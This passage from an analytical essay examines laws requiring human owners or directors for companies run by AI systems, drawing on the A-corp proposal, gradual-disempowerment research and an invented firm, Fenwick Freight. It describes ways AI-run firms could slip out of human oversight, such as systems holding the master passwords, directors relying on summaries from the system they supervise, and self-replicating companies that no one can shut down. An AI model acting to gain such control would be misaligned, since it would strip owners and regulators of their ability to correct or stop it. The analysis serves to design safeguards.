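Bayern's argument is weakest at the founder's withdrawal, which leaves the LLC without members. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a template for state laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, so the argument works only if the founder can exclude that rule in the operating agreement. Fagan sees some support for this in the act, because the 90-day rule is not among the grounds for dissolution that it says an agreement cannot change. New York allows 180 days, or another period set in the agreement. Even so, Fagan is unsure whether such an LLC could lawfully outlast the grace period, and he considers companies without human managers "likely prohibited".

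LoPucki worried that if the method worked, officials would lose a way to deter companies from breaking the law. They can threaten to imprison the humans who run a company, but a company without members would have nobody to imprison. A program could also set up copies of its company elsewhere, in some places in as little as an hour and for as little as $70, so closing one company would not stop the others.

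Ohio's bill banning AI managers comes closer than Idaho's law to covering Bayern's method, but the operating agreement could require the LLC to follow a program's output without appointing the program to any position. The bill also forbids AI from holding a "similar role" to a manager, so a court would have to decide whether the program held one.

A human quota would deal with the company without members more simply, because a register with no humans on it fails a formal test. If a holding company stood in between, officials would have to choose between the two Philippine ways of counting, the control test and the grandfather rule. Suppose humans own 51% of a holding company, the holding company owns 51% of a business, and LLCs without members own the rest of both. The human share of the business would be 51% under the control test and about 26% under the grandfather rule.

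### Would ownership be enough?

Some researchers have a broader reason for wanting humans to remain owners and officers. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose influence over the economy and the state without any AI system seizing power. Companies and governments respond to people partly because they need their work and taxes. That need shrinks as AI systems replace human workers, even though each replacement may be a sensible decision by a firm trying to keep up with its competitors. The paper lists restrictions on AI ownership of assets among possible safeguards.

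In an economy of AI-run firms, shares would matter more to people, because shareholders receive profits whether or not anyone needs their labour. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that owning shares would protect them. His 2025 essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares human owners to Europe's landed aristocrats, who held most of the wealth when industrialisation began but still lost power to the people who built the new industries. Owners who leave every decision to AI systems could likewise keep legal ownership but lose control.

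The Alipay dispute supports Millidge, because Yahoo and SoftBank could not keep the business even though they owned most of Alibaba. But the aristocratic example is less bleak than it sounds. Many of those families stayed rich for generations after they lost power, so ownership might give people a comfortable income for a long time, even if it did not let them govern.

### Human owners, AI managers

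In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that would openly separate ownership from management. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. They propose it because people harmed by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) may be unable to find out who sent it. An agent can copy itself and bring in other companies' agents, and some of these may disappear when the job ends.

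A public register would list each A-corp and its human owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only when recorded there. The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key to sign for the company. The manager could then spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. It could also issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as one to buy services for up to $100. Banks and customers would check each signature against the register.

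Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to require agents to work through A-corps, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle cannot check beforehand whom she is dealing with, and criminals prefer anonymous partners. By default, an A-corp's owners could lose only what they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they had given the A-corp too little money to cover its likely debts, or had told it to break the law.

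Like the state bills, the proposal uses the human owner mainly to give victims someone to pursue, but it goes further by accepting that the owner will not run the business. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would grow rich and hasten the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They reply that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that humans can still vote to ban AI from critical sectors. This reply depends on people keeping political power, which Kulveit and colleagues fear they could also lose.

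Nobody has run this register, but judging by others, it would also show the owner's name without showing who had put up the money. A developer could pay a student to own an A-corp with $1,000 in the bank. If its agents caused $1 million of damage, the victim could recover $1,000 and would then have to persuade a court to hold the developer liable for the rest. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be quick to do so, but the victim would still need evidence of the arrangement.

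If an AI system sets up a profitable business without being told to, Fagan would give the business to the system's owner, much as a farmer owns a calf born to his cow. If nobody can trace the system to an owner, he would usually give the business to the first person who gains control of it, as the law does with wild animals. The government could pay a bounty if nobody found it worth capturing. Fagan wants to make sure that someone pays the taxes and bears the liability.

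He expects some owners to hide on purpose. They could let a system earn money, remove every link to themselves and collect the profits through anonymous payments. Unlike a foreigner in Thailand who puts a false owner on the register, they would leave the register empty. A requirement for human owners or officers would make an empty register a violation, but they could then hire a nominee.

### An invented firm with 51% human shareholders

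Suppose a law requires humans to own at least 51% of every company and to fill at least two seats on its board. Fenwick Freight, an invented company, finds lorries for people with goods to move. It has 1,000 shares with one vote each. Fifty-one people own ten shares each, and an investment company called Tarn owns the other 490. Tarn lets an AI system decide how to vote its shares. Fenwick's only directors are two humans, but another AI system runs the business. It sets prices, hires lorries, pays bills and drafts the papers for board meetings. Nobody has signed a side agreement.

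The 51 human shareholders hold 10 shares each, which gives them 510 votes to Tarn's 490, but they can outvote Tarn only if at least 50 of them vote together. If 49 do, the vote is tied. If 30 turn up to a meeting and all oppose Tarn, they lose by 300 to 490. One person who owned all 510 shares would control the company, so the same quota can give humans complete control or very little. The shareholders might also ask AI assistants how to vote. This would break no law and require no proxy, but AI systems could then decide most of the votes.

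The quota does better at protecting profits. Suppose Fenwick makes $4 million a year before it pays for the system that runs it, and the system's developer charges $1 million. On the system's advice, the directors keep $2.4 million in the business and pay out $600,000 in dividends. The 51 people receive $306,000, or $6,000 each, and own 51% of whatever the retained money earns, whereas Ms Tamm received nothing from her 51% of Lakeside Ferries.

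But the quota does not limit the developer's fee. If the developer raised the fee to $3.9 million, the 51 people would share at most $51,000.

The directors can dismiss the AI system at any time, since it has no employment contract and no right to compensation, but the likely losses may deter them. If no employee knows how to match lorries with loads and a replacement system needs two months to take over, Fenwick could lose about $670,000 of profit and many of its customers. Delta made a similar objection about Virgin America's right to drop the Virgin name.

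The directors' own jobs also depend on Tarn. It can use its 490 votes to remove them unless at least 49 of the 51 people turn up and vote against removal, so it does not need them to sign undated letters of resignation.

The two directors will struggle to know what the system is doing. Suppose it makes 40,000 decisions a month. If each director worked 1,840 hours a year and spent one minute on each decision, they could check 18,400 a month, or 46%, and would have no time for anything else. They will probably rely on summaries written by the system they are supposed to supervise.

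The law may not expect more of the directors. Fagan argues that directors may rely in good faith on their subordinates, whether human or software. Once a system outperforms human specialists, the directors may only have to make sure it stays better, perhaps by keeping it up to date. He points out that nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator's sums by hand. But an accountant can check a sum she doubts, whereas Fenwick's directors cannot easily tell whether a different price would have kept a customer. An outside auditor or a rival developer's system could help them.

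The last test is who controls the bank account, the computer systems and the company's digital signature. If the directors keep the master passwords and give the AI system limited permissions, such as payments of up to $5,000 each and $200,000 a day, they can stop it within minutes. If the system holds the master passwords, the directors must prove their authority to the bank and every other supplier while the system keeps trading. Under the A-corp proposal, the AI manager would hold the master key.

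Holding a company's seal and licences gave the same kind of practical power in China. Requiring humans to hold the master passwords would therefore give them a power that a larger shareholding would not. The rule might also be easy to enforce, because an inspector could ask a director to freeze the system's payments and see whether it worked. This is all inferred from an invented firm, so it can show how such a law might fail but not how often it would.

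### Where the comparison with foreign owners fails

Halden, the company behind Lakeside Ferries, took the profits, signed the contracts and could be punished. Fenwick may have no such company or person behind it. Its shareholders bought their shares with their own money and keep their dividends, so they would pass Thailand's bank-statement check, and an inspector would find no side agreements. Its directors lawfully handed the decisions to the AI system, perhaps one at a time, because it was cheaper or better than the employees it replaced.

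Fenwick's AI system manages the company but has put in no money, so it would show only some of the signs that the Philippine Supreme Court used in the Palawan mining case. Under the American airline test, the system would clearly have a substantial ability to influence the business. But so would the software in many companies that nobody suspects of evasion, and a rule that all of them failed would be useless.

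Lawmakers could instead reserve certain decisions for humans, as Oregon reserves some for doctors. These might include selling the company, borrowing large sums, changing the AI system and appointing directors. A court could check the records to see whether a human had made each decision. It would have more trouble telling whether that person had thought about the decision or merely approved what the system recommended.

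The party responsible is also harder to punish. A Thai court can imprison a foreigner and his nominees, but not an AI system. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law could still deter AI systems by taking an A-corp's money, because a system that pursues goals needs money and computing power to reach them. This would work only if the system foresaw the penalty and changed its behaviour to avoid it. A fine on Fenwick would reduce the value of shares that belong mostly to 51 people who have done nothing wrong.

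An AI system's legal position is also weaker than a foreign investor's. Halden at least had contracts it could ask a court to enforce. An AI system cannot own the shares, sue the shareholders or hold an option over their stakes. If Fenwick's shareholders and directors decide to take back the business, no one can use a proxy to stop them. Arbel and colleagues concede that the human owner of an A-corp could take all its money as dividends and close it.

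People already hold property for AI systems in this way. In 2024 the American investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, later described plans for a legal entity to hold its assets. If whoever controlled the money kept it for themselves, the chatbot could not sue them.

Foreign investors in China fear that the registered owner will defect, but under a requirement for human owners or officers, the ability to defect is the main protection that people have. That ability is worth little if they do not notice a problem, cannot agree on what to do or no longer know how to run the business, and the requirement would not prevent any of these. A company that kept trained staff and a working alternative to its AI system would be in a better position, but it would have higher costs than competitors that did not.

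The comparison holds much better when a person or company does control the AI system. If one developer's system ran 1,000 firms like Fenwick for $1 million a year each, the developer would collect $1 billion annually, and a single change to its software could alter decisions in all of them. Each firm could still meet the 51% quota and have two human directors. The developer would resemble a medical management company that runs practices through doctors who own them in name, and lawmakers could treat it similarly, forbidding it to choose its customers' directors, vote their shares, withhold their passwords or penalise them for switching to another system.
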